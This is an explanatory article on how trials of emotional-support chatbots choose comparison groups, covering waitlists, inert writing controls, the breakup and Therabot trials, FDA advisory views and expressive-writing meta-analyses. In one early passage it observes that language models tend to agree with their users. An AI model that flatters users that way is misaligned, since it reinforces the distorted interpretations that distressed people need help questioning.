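# Writing controls in trials of chatbots for emotional support

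## Why people may feel better after talking to a chatbot

People may feel better after talking to a chatbot partly because typing out a problem may bring relief on its own. To account for this, a trial of a chatbot for emotional support can include a writing control, a comparison group whose members write about what is troubling them but get no reply.

Suppose a woman who cannot stop worrying about a quarrel with her sister spends 20 minutes describing it to a chatbot and answering questions about it. She feels better afterward, and still does a week later. At least seven things could have produced the change: recovery with time, regression to the mean, repeated questionnaires, expectancy, attention, putting the problem into words, and the chatbot's replies.

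### Seven possible causes

The simplest explanation is that people recover with time. Quarrels pass, and low mood often lifts without treatment. *Statistical Issues in TBI Clinical Studies* summarises a meta-analysis by Posternak and Miller, in which the depressive symptoms of people on waiting lists fell by 10 to 15% within 2 to 20 weeks and about a fifth of these people recovered fully.

Regression to the mean is a statistical effect that looks like recovery. Mood goes up and down, and people look for help, or qualify for a trial, when it is down. Their next measurement will then tend to be better even if nothing lasting has changed. In *Minimal clinically important difference on the Beck Depression Inventory*, Button, Kounali and colleagues (2015) looked at patients in three depression trials who said they felt "the same" as at their last visit. These patients' depression scores still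 dropped over the first interval, by 6.4 points on a 63-point scale in two of the trials and by 4.4 in the third, but barely changed over later intervals. Button and colleagues attributed the early drop to entry rules that favour people having a bad day.

Repeating a questionnaire can also lower scores, because people tend to report more distress the first time they answer. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, found this in four field studies. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, tested it on a larger scale. They recruited everyone on the same day, randomly assigned them to start the surveys earlier or later, and compared the groups on a day when both completed the same survey. People answering for the first time reported more anxiety, with a standardized effect size of 0.33. A standardized effect size (written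 d or g) is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. On questionnaires about symptoms over the past two weeks, the kind most trials use, the elevation was only 0.12 to 0.13.

In *Little evidence for consistent initial elevation bias*, Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022) looked at seven diary studies and found no reliable initial elevation in negative feelings. Anvari and colleagues object that those analyses followed the same people over time without a randomized comparison, so real changes in mood could have hidden the bias. The objection seems fair, and it is safer to assume a small bias. That bias may explain part of the drop that Button and colleagues saw, since participants are usually still new to the questionnaire when a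 trial's first interval starts.

Expectancy is how much participants believe their assigned activity will help them. It could raise their hope or effort, or it could just make their answers more generous at the end of the trial. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* (Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues, 2026) cites a synthesis of 81 samples in which patients who expected more from psychotherapy improved somewhat more (a correlation of 0.18), and a further analysis in which the link was about as strong for digital treatment. These are correlations, and the optimistic patients may have done well anyway. Expectations also don't fully determine the outcome. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial in which participants expected more from a human therapist, but social anxiety fell almost as much when AI gave the feedback.

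Attention is the experience of having someone, or something, take an interest in you. In a trial, it includes reminders, questions about how participants are doing, and the research team in the background. Much of a chatbot's attention comes through its replies, so attention and the replies are hard to separate completely.

Users may feel better because they have put the problem into words. A woman who explains a quarrel to a chatbot has to decide where the story starts, what hurt, and what she is afraid will happen next. While typing, she may notice something she had missed while brooding, and she could have noticed it by writing about the quarrel without a chatbot.

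A chatbot's reply can also comfort the writer, ask about something they have avoided, or suggest another way to interpret events. But it can make things worse. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is little help to someone whose interpretation of events is the problem.

### What a comparison group removes

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to the treatment or a comparison group, so the groups start out alike on average. Subtracting one group's improvement from the other's cancels whatever affects both groups equally and leaves only the effects of what differs between them.

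Depressive symptoms can improve considerably in people who don't receive the treatment being tested. Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, pooled the control groups of 107 trials of digital treatments for depression, with 11,803 people. Their symptoms had fallen by 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks, and by 0.81 when measured at 25 to 48 weeks. Some of these people were receiving ordinary care or information leaflets, so the improvement reflects more than the passage of time. Still, an app maker that reported only its users' before-and-after scores would be crediting its app with all such improvement.

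Many trials use a waitlist control, a group that gets nothing during the trial and is offered the treatment afterwards. Subtracting this group's improvement from the chatbot group's removes the effects of recovery with time, regression to the mean and repeated questionnaires. The remaining difference combines the effects of expectancy, attention, the user's writing and the chatbot's replies. Other kinds of control group remove more of these effects.

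The most important control here is the inert writing control, in which people write about their own problem without receiving replies. They get the same opening prompt and the same amount of time as the chatbot group. The difference in outcome between the two groups is called the added effect, which is what the replies contribute beyond the effect of putting the problem into words.

In an inert writing control, "inert" means that participants get no reply to what they write. Their topics are as emotional as those the chatbot's users discuss, and the writing may well do them good. In research on writing as a therapy, control groups more often write about something unemotional, such as their plans for the day, which is called neutral-topic writing here. A chatbot that beats neutral-topic writing does more than typing and sitting still for 20 minutes. But only the chatbot's users put their troubles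 into words, so the comparison can't show whether they needed a reply.

### The breakup trial

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial of *overit*, a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for people getting over a breakup. In a session of about 20 minutes, the chatbot first asks for the story of the breakup and looks for a harsh belief, such as "I'm not good enough". It then goes through the evidence for and against that belief, raises "what if" alternatives, and helps the user put into words what has changed.

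The researchers recruited 254 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online panel. They randomly assigned 121 to the chatbot group and 133 to a control group that only filled in surveys. All participants completed the Breakup Distress Scale, a 16-item questionnaire, at the start, and the researchers asked them to complete it again seven days later.

Among the 171 people who completed the second questionnaire, average scores fell by 9.23 points in the chatbot group and 3.68 points in the control group, a difference of 5.55 points. Dividing this difference by the combined standard deviation of individual changes in the two groups, about 8 points, gives the reported effect size of 0.70. An analysis that also used the starting scores of people who later dropped out gave a difference of 5.36 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.03 to 7.69.

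So the chatbot session as a whole very probably helped over that week. The control group also improved. After a week in which they received only questions from the trial, 68.5% of its members were less distressed, and their average improvement was two fifths of the chatbot group's.

It is harder to say what the 5.55 points consist of. The table lists the causes at work in each group, and those that would be at work in a writing group, which the trial did not have.

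| Possible cause | Chatbot group | Survey-only group | Inert writing group (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression to the mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated questionnaires | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expectancy | Yes | Probably little | Some, perhaps less than with a chatbot |
| Attention | Yes | Little | Time set aside, but no listener |
| Putting the problem into words | Yes | Little | Yes |
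| Replies | Yes | No | No |

The difference between the groups includes the effects of expectancy and every factor listed below it. Suppose a third group had written about their breakups for 20 minutes on a blank page. If their distress had fallen by 8 points, the added effect of the replies would have been about 1.2 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, which few users would notice. If it had fallen by 4.5 points, the added effect would have been 4.7 points, and nearly all the benefit would have depended on getting replies. The published results are equally consistent with both possibilities, and reanalysing the data can't show which is right because nobody in the trial wrote at length without getting a reply.

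Menzel and colleagues found that participants who reported a sudden insight during the session improved more. They estimated that insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. This does not show that the chatbot's replies were responsible, since a person writing alone can also have an insight. One participant realised "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship", which people might also realise while writing in a diary. Another credited the chatbot: "it gave me insights that I just couldn't see myself". That is some evidence that the replies helped, though people are not always good judges of what changed their minds.

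Chatbot users also saw their own distress score before the conversation, converted to a "recovery score" out of 100, while control participants did not. Seeing a score may prompt reflection or affect later answers. Menzel and colleagues point out that a later questionnaire showed no score and that the chatbot group's distress did not rise again, so the display is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

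That later questionnaire went out about a month after the session. By then, much of the gap had closed because the control group had improved while the chatbot group kept its gains. The chatbot group was 9.84 points below its starting level and the control group 7.26, a difference of 2.58 points (d = 0.26). Menzel and colleagues suggest that the session may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway. A few easier weeks are worth having for someone in the middle of a breakup, but recovering sooner is a more modest benefit than ending up better off in the long run.

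Menzel and colleagues write that their control group cannot separate the effects of their method from those of self-disclosure, time spent reflecting, expectancy, or simply having a responsive conversation. They call for trials with active controls, such as a supportive chatbot and, ideally, a chatbot that encourages reflection without challenging beliefs. These trials would show whether challenging beliefs matters, but because both controls reply to the user, they would not show whether the user needed a chatbot at all.

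### Therabot

The best-known trial in the field, of a chatbot called Therabot, has the same limitation. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot on dialogues between therapists and patients that experts wrote for the purpose. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the study as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. It enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and unprompted access for four more. The other 104 were a waitlist control group. They got the app after eight weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*.

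Dartmouth's announcement reported average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. Those percentages are the Therabot group's improvement, without subtracting the waitlist group's. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal, gives figures for both groups. On a 27-point depression questionnaire, the Therabot group's score had dropped by 6.13 points after four weeks and the waitlist group's by 2.63. After eight weeks the drops were 7.93 and 4.22, so people still waiting for the app had improved more than half as much as those who had it. Therabot still had a real advantage of 3.5 to 3.7 points. For anxiety, the effect size was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, which is large by the usual convention.

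In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025), the app group's advantage over the waiting group could have several causes. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with the app, so they received many replies and put a lot into words. They also got some human attention, because staff reviewed the chatbot's messages, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. The researchers tried to keep contact with the two groups similar where they could, but everyone knew whether they had the app or were waiting for it, so the groups may have had different expectations of getting better.

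Jacobson, the study's senior author, compared the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial had no therapy group, so his comparison relies on other studies with different patients and controls. Heinz and colleagues recommend that future research include an active control condition and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length. In July 2026, Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reported that several more trials of Therabot were finishing or about to start, but did not specify what they would compare it with.

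## Choosing what to compare the chatbot with

*The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mohr, Spring and colleagues, 2009) argues that a trial's result depends on the comparison group as much as on the treatment. The same chatbot can therefore have a large effect in one trial and almost none in another because the second control group did something that also helped.

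Researchers could compare a chatbot for emotional support with at least seven kinds of group. The table lists them, from people who get nothing to people who talk to another person.

| Comparison group | What its members do | What the chatbot's advantage over them measures |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | Nothing for now; they get the chatbot later | Expectancy, attention, writing and replies together, plus any harm from waiting |
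| Neutral-topic writing | Write about something unemotional, such as plans for the day | Putting the problem into words, plus the replies |
| Inert writing | Write about their own problem, from the same opening prompt and for the same time, with no reply | The replies, including the attention and extra expectancy that come with them (the added effect) |
| Structured writing exercise | Follow fixed written prompts that carry a therapeutic technique | Whether a conversation improves on the same technique on a page |
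| Scripted bot | Type into a chat window that gives everyone the same canned replies | Whether replies need to fit what the person wrote |
| General-purpose chatbot | Discuss the problem with an ordinary AI assistant | Whether a purpose-built chatbot improves on what people already have |
| Human supporter | Discuss the problem with a volunteer or therapist | What people gain or lose when software replies instead of a person |

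A structured writing exercise would be a suitable comparison for the breakup chatbot described earlier. Researchers could print the chatbot's steps for questioning a harsh belief as a worksheet. If the worksheet group improved as much as the chatbot group, the improvement could be attributed to the steps, and people could get the same benefit without the conversation.

A scripted bot would answer every message with a line such as "Thank you for telling me that. What happened next?" One advantage over a blank page is that its users would also be chatting, so they might expect as much help as the chatbot's users do. However, anyone used to modern chatbots would probably notice the script within a few messages. They might find that more annoying than getting no reply, which would make the real chatbot seem better than it is.

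### The added effect as a difference between averages

Suppose average distress falls by 3 points in a waitlist group, 6 points in an inert writing group and 8 points in a chatbot group. The added effect is the chatbot group's average improvement minus the writing group's, or 8 − 6 = 2 points. The chatbot's 5-point advantage over the waitlist is the sum of this added effect and the writing group's 3-point advantage over the waitlist.

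These are averages, so an added effect of 2 points could mean that every user gained 2 extra points from the replies, or that a fifth gained 10 and the rest gained nothing. The trial can't show directly which happened, because nobody is in both groups.

Crediting writing with 3 of the chatbot's 5 points and the replies with the other 2 assumes that writing helps equally with or without replies, and that replies help equally whatever the person has written. This assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, because each reply affects what the user writes next.

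A hypothetical trial with four groups shows how the assumption can fail. Everyone in it has recently quarrelled with a relative. The first group only fills in questionnaires. The second reads comforting messages and advice about family quarrels that the chatbot wrote for a general audience, but writes nothing. The third writes about the quarrel and gets no reply, and the fourth uses the chatbot. The table shows each group's average fall in distress in three invented sets of results.

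| Group | Ingredients add up | Replies deepen the writing | Replies cut the writing short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Messages only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chatbot | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Added effect (chatbot minus writing) | 1 | 4 | −1 |

The group that only receives messages improves by 1 point more than the group that only fills in questionnaires, and the group that only writes improves by 3 points more. If these effects are additive, the chatbot group should improve by 7 points: 3 from questionnaires, 1 from messages and 3 from writing.

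Now suppose the replies deepen the writing. A woman writing on a blank page describes what her sister said and stops. When the chatbot asks what she is afraid will happen next, she spends ten minutes on a worry she would otherwise have left out. The chatbot group improves by 10 points, 3 more than if the effects of the writing and the messages simply added together. Those 3 points depend on both the question and the writing it prompted, so they can't be credited to either alone. Writing adds 3 points for people who get no messages and 6 points for people who do. Its share of the chatbot's total benefit of 7 points can therefore be correctly calculated as either 43% or 86%.

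Replies can also interrupt users' writing. If the chatbot offers advice after two sentences, users may never write the rest of the story. In the last column, users improve by only 5 points, and the added effect is negative even though the messages do some good on their own. A developer with that result might do better by making the chatbot reply less often than by improving its advice.

In all three cases, someone choosing between the chatbot and a blank page can rely on the added effect to judge which will help more on average. But the added effect doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from each source. Even the four-group trial separates the sources imperfectly, because general messages about quarrels are a poor substitute for replies to one person's account.

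Researchers can look for such effects by comparing what the two groups wrote. But correcting for them by comparing only people who wrote the same amount would lose the balance that random assignment created. The chatbot's replies influence how much people write, so chatbot users who wrote two pages may differ from people who wrote two pages without replies.

### Why waitlists make treatments look better

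*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) reports considerable evidence that waitlists like the one in Therabot's trial inflate the measured effects of therapy for depression, though the exact causes are unclear.

One possible cause is that being on a waitlist holds people back. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa and colleagues, 2014) combined 49 trials, with 2,730 participants, that compared cognitive behavioural therapy for depression with a waitlist, no treatment or a psychological placebo. A nocebo, the opposite of a placebo, makes people worse because they expect it to. The paper used network meta-analysis, which can compare two control groups even when few trials contain both. If therapy beats a waitlist by more than it beats no treatment, people on waitlists presumably did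 worse than people who got no treatment.

The odds of responding, meaning improving enough to count as a success, were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7). If 20% of people on a waitlist responded, that ratio would mean 42% of people with no treatment did, with a confidence interval from about 25% to 59%.

There are reasons to doubt this finding. The difference did not persist when Furukawa and colleagues tried to adjust for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results. They also could not run their planned analyses of high-quality trials alone. Indirect comparisons can mislead if the trials with waitlists enrolled different kinds of patients from the trials without them.

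A later analysis by Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*, points the same way. They searched for trials published up to January 2019 and found that people given no treatment, a placebo pill or a psychological placebo were more likely to respond than people on a waitlist. The support is only partly independent, because Furukawa worked on both analyses and both draw on the same field of trials.

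Waiting could plausibly slow recovery. Mohr and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes ask people on a waitlist not to seek other treatment, which may discourage them from getting help they would otherwise have found. Being assigned to nothing may also convince people that they won't improve. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* adds that symptoms may persist because people are anticipating treatment. People in a true no-treatment group know that the trial won't treat them, so they don't have that reason to put off dealing with the problem.

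*Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* also tested the waitlist itself, and concluded that researchers should be cautious about the ethics of putting people who are ready to change on a waitlist. People who sign up for a trial of an emotional support chatbot are often ready to change. For example, a man who has decided to deal with his breakup may put it off for eight weeks if he learns that he has to wait that long for the chatbot.

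There is strong evidence that waitlists give larger effects, but only suggestive evidence that they do so by harming people. In a chatbot trial, a waitlist can also bias the result in the other direction. People on the waitlist can open a free AI assistant the same evening, and if many do, the chatbot's measured advantage will shrink. Researchers should ask them at the end of the trial whether they used one.

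People in an inert writing group don't have to wait, because they are given something to do straight away. But they may still be disappointed that they didn't get the chatbot. A trial that advertises for people who want to try an AI therapist and then assigns half of them to a writing task could recreate part of the waitlist's problem.

### Controls that resemble the treatment

Psychotherapy researchers have long tried to improve on waitlists with attention controls, which match the treatment in time, contact and plausibility but leave out the ingredient being tested. Typically, patients meet a sympathetic therapist who doesn't use the technique being tested. The quality of these controls varies greatly and affects the results.

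*Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy* (Baskin and colleagues, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 21 studies that compared a therapy with a psychological placebo. Baskin and colleagues checked whether each placebo matched the therapy in structure: the number and length of sessions, group or individual format, the therapists' training, and whether patients could talk about their own concerns. Therapy had a moderate advantage over placebos that did not match (d of about 0.47), but an advantage of only about 0.15 over those that did.

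A small difference between therapy and a well-matched placebo can be interpreted in two ways. The specific techniques of therapy may contribute little, with most of the benefit coming from common factors such as attention, hope and a plausible rationale. Or the placebo may itself be a form of therapy, so that the trial compares two useful treatments. Either way, a poorly matched control exaggerates what the technique adds. Later work on the dodo bird verdict, the claim that genuine psychotherapies produce about equal results, involves the same dispute.

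If chatbot users spend 20 minutes discussing whatever is troubling them, while the control group writes for five minutes on a topic the researchers picked, the chatbot will have an advantage that doesn't come from its replies. The writing group needs the same amount of time, number of sessions and freedom to choose a topic.

A writing control avoids some of the usual difficulties with attention controls because it has no therapist. Mohr and colleagues note that researchers often tell the therapists in attention control groups what not to do without telling them what to do. It is also hard to find therapists who believe in a treatment designed to lack its main ingredient, and their lack of enthusiasm may affect patients. But researchers still write the instructions for a writing control, and they can easily make the chatbot sound exciting and the writing sound like a chore.

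In Mohr and colleagues' terms, inert writing is closer to a component control than to a placebo. A component control keeps one part of a treatment and leaves out another. For example, researchers can compare relaxation training plus cognitive therapy for anxiety with relaxation training alone. In *Where are the specific ingredients*, Ahn and Wampold regard such studies as the closest test of whether a treatment's specific ingredients matter. But the remaining component may work well, leaving only a small difference between the groups. Mohr and colleagues warn that these trials often have too few participants to detect that difference, and that researchers then wrongly conclude there is none.

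### Different decisions need different comparisons

Not every trial should use the toughest control available. In April 2017 the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, convened a panel to settle disputes about control groups. *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019) reports the panel's advice that the best comparison is the one that serves the trial's main purpose. Researchers should decide on that purpose first, and only then consider whether the comparison is practical and what its limitations are.

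The panel thought that many arguments about control groups are really about what the trial is for. It also criticised the habit of judging a trial's rigour by how hard its control group is to beat. A waitlist trial can show whether a treatment works at all, but it is a mistake to use its result to answer a different question, such as whether the treatment's special technique works.

The choice of control also depends on the treatment's stage of development. Mohr and colleagues consider a waitlist acceptable in an early trial, because a demanding control could make a promising treatment look useless before anyone has had time to improve it. In later trials, the greater danger is that people adopt an ineffective treatment, so the controls should be stronger. *Control conditions for randomised trials of behavioural interventions in psychiatry* (Gold and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing the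 control by both the stage of development and the risk to patients. Twenty minutes of writing is a reasonable control for someone upset about a quarrel, but it would be hard to justify on its own for someone with severe depression, for which effective treatment exists.

By these standards, a waitlist was a defensible control for the first trial of Therabot. It would be much harder to defend in later trials, where the question is how much of the benefit depends on the chatbot.

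#### A scientist studying how chatbots help

To test whether a chatbot's replies matter, researchers need a comparison that differs from the chatbot as little as possible except in the replies. The natural choice is to have people write without getting a reply. Adding a group that uses a scripted bot would help separate the effect of what the replies say from the effect of getting a reply at all. If the chatbot group did much better than the writing group but no better than the scripted bot group, the chatbot's apparent understanding of the problem would explain little of the benefit.

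Researchers might also add a waitlist or no-treatment group. Without one, equal improvement in the chatbot and writing groups could mean that both activities helped or that participants would have recovered with time anyway.

#### A regulator deciding whether to allow a product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to treat mental illness. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss devices based on generative AI. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

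FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a staff briefing paper written for discussion that sets no official requirements, describes how companies usually test digital treatments. Because many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, the control group typically gets something that matches the device in every respect except "the specific therapeutic element". The briefing lists features that can be matched, including time on task, frequency of use, ease of use and privacy protections.

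The right control for a chatbot depends largely on what counts as the therapeutic element. If it is a technique, such as challenging harsh beliefs, the matching control is a friendly chatbot that leaves the technique out. If it is the conversation, the matching control is a writing page in the same app. A chatbot could outperform either control without outperforming the other. For instance, an ordinary supportive chatbot might work as well as one that uses the technique, and both might work better than writing.

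FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the members' view that waitlists "may not be ideal controls" for such studies. The minutes, published as the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), are firmer and record that the committee supported "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". Neither document specifies which comparator a company should use, and the committee only advises the agency.

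Health plans and employers already rely on the Peterson Health Technology Institute's evaluations of digital health products. In the committee's discussion, the institute's Caroline Pearson presented favourable findings on self-guided tools for depression and anxiety. Torous was concerned that many of the underlying studies had used waitlists or other inactive controls. Pearson agreed that this was a valid issue and said the institute had already separated its results by type of control.

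Regulators usually want to know whether patients benefit more from the chatbot than from a credible alternative. An inert writing page can serve as that alternative if participants believe it might help them. If they think it is a dummy, much of the expectancy effect remains in the comparison, and a structured writing exercise or another digital treatment would be a better control.

#### A health service deciding what to pay for

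A health service has to consider what it could offer for less. In the invented averages from earlier, distress fell by 3 points on a waitlist, 6 with inert writing and 8 with the chatbot. If the chatbot costs £30 per patient, the service pays £6 for each point of improvement over the waitlist. But a sheet of paper with a writing prompt costs almost nothing and delivers 3 of those 5 points, so the service would be paying £30 for the other 2, or £15 each.

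Another free alternative is a general-purpose chatbot, which many patients already use for emotional support. A service considering a specialised product should want to know whether it is safer and improves symptoms more than a general-purpose chatbot, and a trial that compares the product only with inert writing can't show this.

### If people would never keep a journal

A developer could object to a writing control because most people who are upset will not write for 20 minutes on their own, however much it might help them. If a chatbot gets them to write, that is a benefit of the chatbot, and a trial that makes the control group write too does not measure it.

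The objection is right about trials that recruit people who agree to complete a 20-minute session, whichever activity they are assigned. Researchers learn how replies affect people who do the activity, but little about who would have done it unasked. For example, the FDA committee's hypothetical patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. Software could help her more, even if therapy works better for people who accept it.

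Researchers can measure the benefit of offering a chatbot by randomly assigning access instead of a session. One group gets access to the chatbot and the other to a writing page, and people are free to use or ignore what they get. At the end, researchers compare everyone in the two groups, including people who never opened the chatbot or the page. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison.

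Suppose the chatbot's replies add nothing, and anyone who uses either the chatbot or the page improves by 3 points more than they otherwise would have. If 60 of every 100 people offered the chatbot use it, and 20 of every 100 offered the page do, the average benefit per person offered is 1.8 points for the chatbot and 0.6 for the page. The chatbot's average benefit is three times as large entirely because more people use it.

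Researchers should not compare only the 60 people who used the chatbot with the 20 who wrote on a blank page. People who choose to write on a blank page may be unusually motivated or fond of writing, which would make the two groups different. To learn about both the chatbot's replies and engagement, researchers need one trial in which both groups complete a session and another in which people are free to ignore the offer. They could also run both as parts of one larger trial.

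The second trial could include a group that is offered nothing. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* suggests that no-treatment groups may be relevant when the people being studied usually receive no care. That is true of many people who would neither see a therapist nor keep a journal.

Whether engagement should count as part of the chatbot's effect depends on what the developer claims. Mohr and colleagues advise against designing a control group to cancel out general factors, such as attention, when those factors are integral to the treatment and the trial is testing whether the treatment works. If a developer claims that its chatbot gets people to work through their problems, engagement can reasonably count as part of the effect. But a claim that the chatbot's responses help people see things differently is about the replies, so testing it requires the inert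 writing control.

Heavy use also doesn't prove that a chatbot helps. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, told the FDA committee that very few people keep using most digital tools, and that generative AI tools risk promoting engagement without clinical value. Someone who returns to a chatbot every night to go over the same quarrel may be getting worse. An offer trial should measure distress as well as use, and run long enough for the novelty to wear off.

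A developer who counts engagement as a benefit also has to show that the chatbot produces more of it than simpler methods would. A writing page could send daily prompts, as Therabot did, each with a question to start people off. If the prompts raised the number of people who wrote from 20 in 100 to 50 in 100, most of the chatbot's advantage in the example would disappear.

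## How much writing helps by itself

The more writing helps by itself, the less of a chatbot user's improvement can be due to the replies. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly through expressive writing. In these studies, people write freely about their deepest thoughts and feelings about a stressful event, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on several days. On average, this helps slightly more than writing about a neutral topic, by about 0.15 standard deviations in the largest meta-analysis.

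### The first experiment

In *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, Pennebaker and Beall (1986) tested whether people would stay healthier if they described an upsetting experience. They had students write about it rather than tell a friend, because a friend would also have offered sympathy and advice.

One study randomly assigned 46 psychology students to four groups. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and wrote for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. One group described trivial things, such as their living room or their shoes. The other three groups wrote about upsetting experiences in their own lives. One described only their feelings, another only the facts, and the third both. Deaths were the most common subject, but 20% of these essays were about trouble with a boyfriend or girlfriend, and 16% about fights involving parents or friends.

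In the table, the change in negative mood is the average difference between ratings just before and just after a session. Visits are the average number of times each student went to the campus health centre for illness, in the 11 weeks before the experiment and in the six months after it began.

| Group | Students | Change in negative mood | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial topics | 12 | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
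| Feelings only | 12 | +1.7 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts only | 11 | +0.6 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Facts and feelings | 11 | +3.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Students who wrote about both facts and feelings felt worse straight afterwards, but they were the only group whose visits for illness did not go up. Some increase was likely in every group, because the period after the writing was more than twice as long as the period before it.

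These averages depend on very few visits. The 11 students who wrote about facts and feelings made 6 visits before the experiment and 6 after it, while the 12 who wrote about trivial things made 4 before and 16 after. A few students who happened to be ill often that winter could account for much of that gap, and the difference among the four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). After the last session, the researchers had also told the students that writing might improve their health. Pennebaker and Beall called the results "promising rather than definitive".

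### From 0.47 to 0.15

*Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998) combined 13 randomized experiments with 806 physically and psychologically healthy participants. The control groups wrote about neutral topics, and outcomes were measured at least a month after the writing. The average effect across outcomes as different as immune function, mood and school grades was d = 0.47, close to the conventional value for a moderate effect. The effect on psychological well-being alone was 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 puts the average person in the expressive-writing group ahead of about 68% of the control group.

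In *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006), Frattaroli combined 146 randomized studies, many of them dissertations, and found a much smaller average effect, r = 0.075. Here r is the correlation between which group people were in and how well they did. We need to convert it to d to compare it with the earlier result.

Suppose two groups of equal size have averages that are d standard deviations apart. Each group's average is then d/2 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is d²/4, while the variance within each group is 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) The square of r is the share of the total variance that lies between the groups:

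r² = (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4) = d² / (d² + 4)

Solving for d gives:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

An r of 0.075 is equivalent to a d of 0.15, since d is about twice r for effects this small. With a d of 0.15, the average writer does better than 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if writing had no effect.

The estimate probably fell for several reasons. The early studies were few and mostly small, and one of them, with 40 participants, had an effect of 2.06. Leaving it out lowers Smyth's average to 0.41. Later researchers also tested expressive writing with a much wider range of people, including those with serious illnesses, and Frattaroli included their studies.

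The two analyses also used different statistical models. Smyth's fixed-effects model supports conclusions about the 13 studies themselves. Frattaroli's random-effects model allows the true effect to vary from study to study, so its average is a better guide to what a new trial would find.

Smyth had considered that disappointing studies might be missing, and calculated that it would take 199 unseen studies with no effect to make the average statistically insignificant. This is good evidence that writing has some effect, but an average can shrink a great deal and still be significant, as the later average of 0.15 was.

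*Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?* (Lee, Kim and Lim, 2023) combined 29 studies, not all of them randomized, and found an effect of g = 0.33. But the results were lopsided in a way that suggested unfavourable findings had gone unpublished. When Lee and colleagues estimated the missing results and added them, the effect fell to 0.16, almost the same as Frattaroli's.

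Many chatbot trials measure depressive symptoms, and the evidence that writing reduces these is weaker still. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) combined 39 randomized trials in physically healthy adults, excluding trials that selected people for trauma or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The control groups wrote about neutral topics or were on a waitlist. Expressive writing had no significant long-term effect. Frattaroli had found a significant effect on depression, but it was small enough to be easy to miss (r = 0.073). *The Effects of Expressive Writing Interventions for Patients With Cancer* (Oh and Kim) found a small benefit for physical symptoms and no significant benefit for psychological ones.

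More recent reviews have not brought the estimate back up. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 experiments in which people wrote about pleasant subjects, such as the best future they could imagine for themselves. The writing improved happiness and optimism more consistently than it reduced stress or anxiety. Hoult and colleagues rated the quality of every study as poor or fair.

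Guasconi, Dibennardo and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, found only seven studies, one of them randomized. In one study, stress scores fell from 50.88 to 31.70 after an online writing programme, but that is a before-and-after change among only the 31 of 58 starters who finished. In another, 1,103 nurses enrolled, 430 completed at least one session and 154 completed all five, and stress did not fall significantly.

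### What 0.15 does not include

Someone who writes about a problem would notice a much larger improvement than the effect of 0.15. In most of these trials the control group also wrote, but about something neutral, such as a room. The effect therefore includes only the added benefit of writing about a problem, not recovery with time or anything else the two groups shared.

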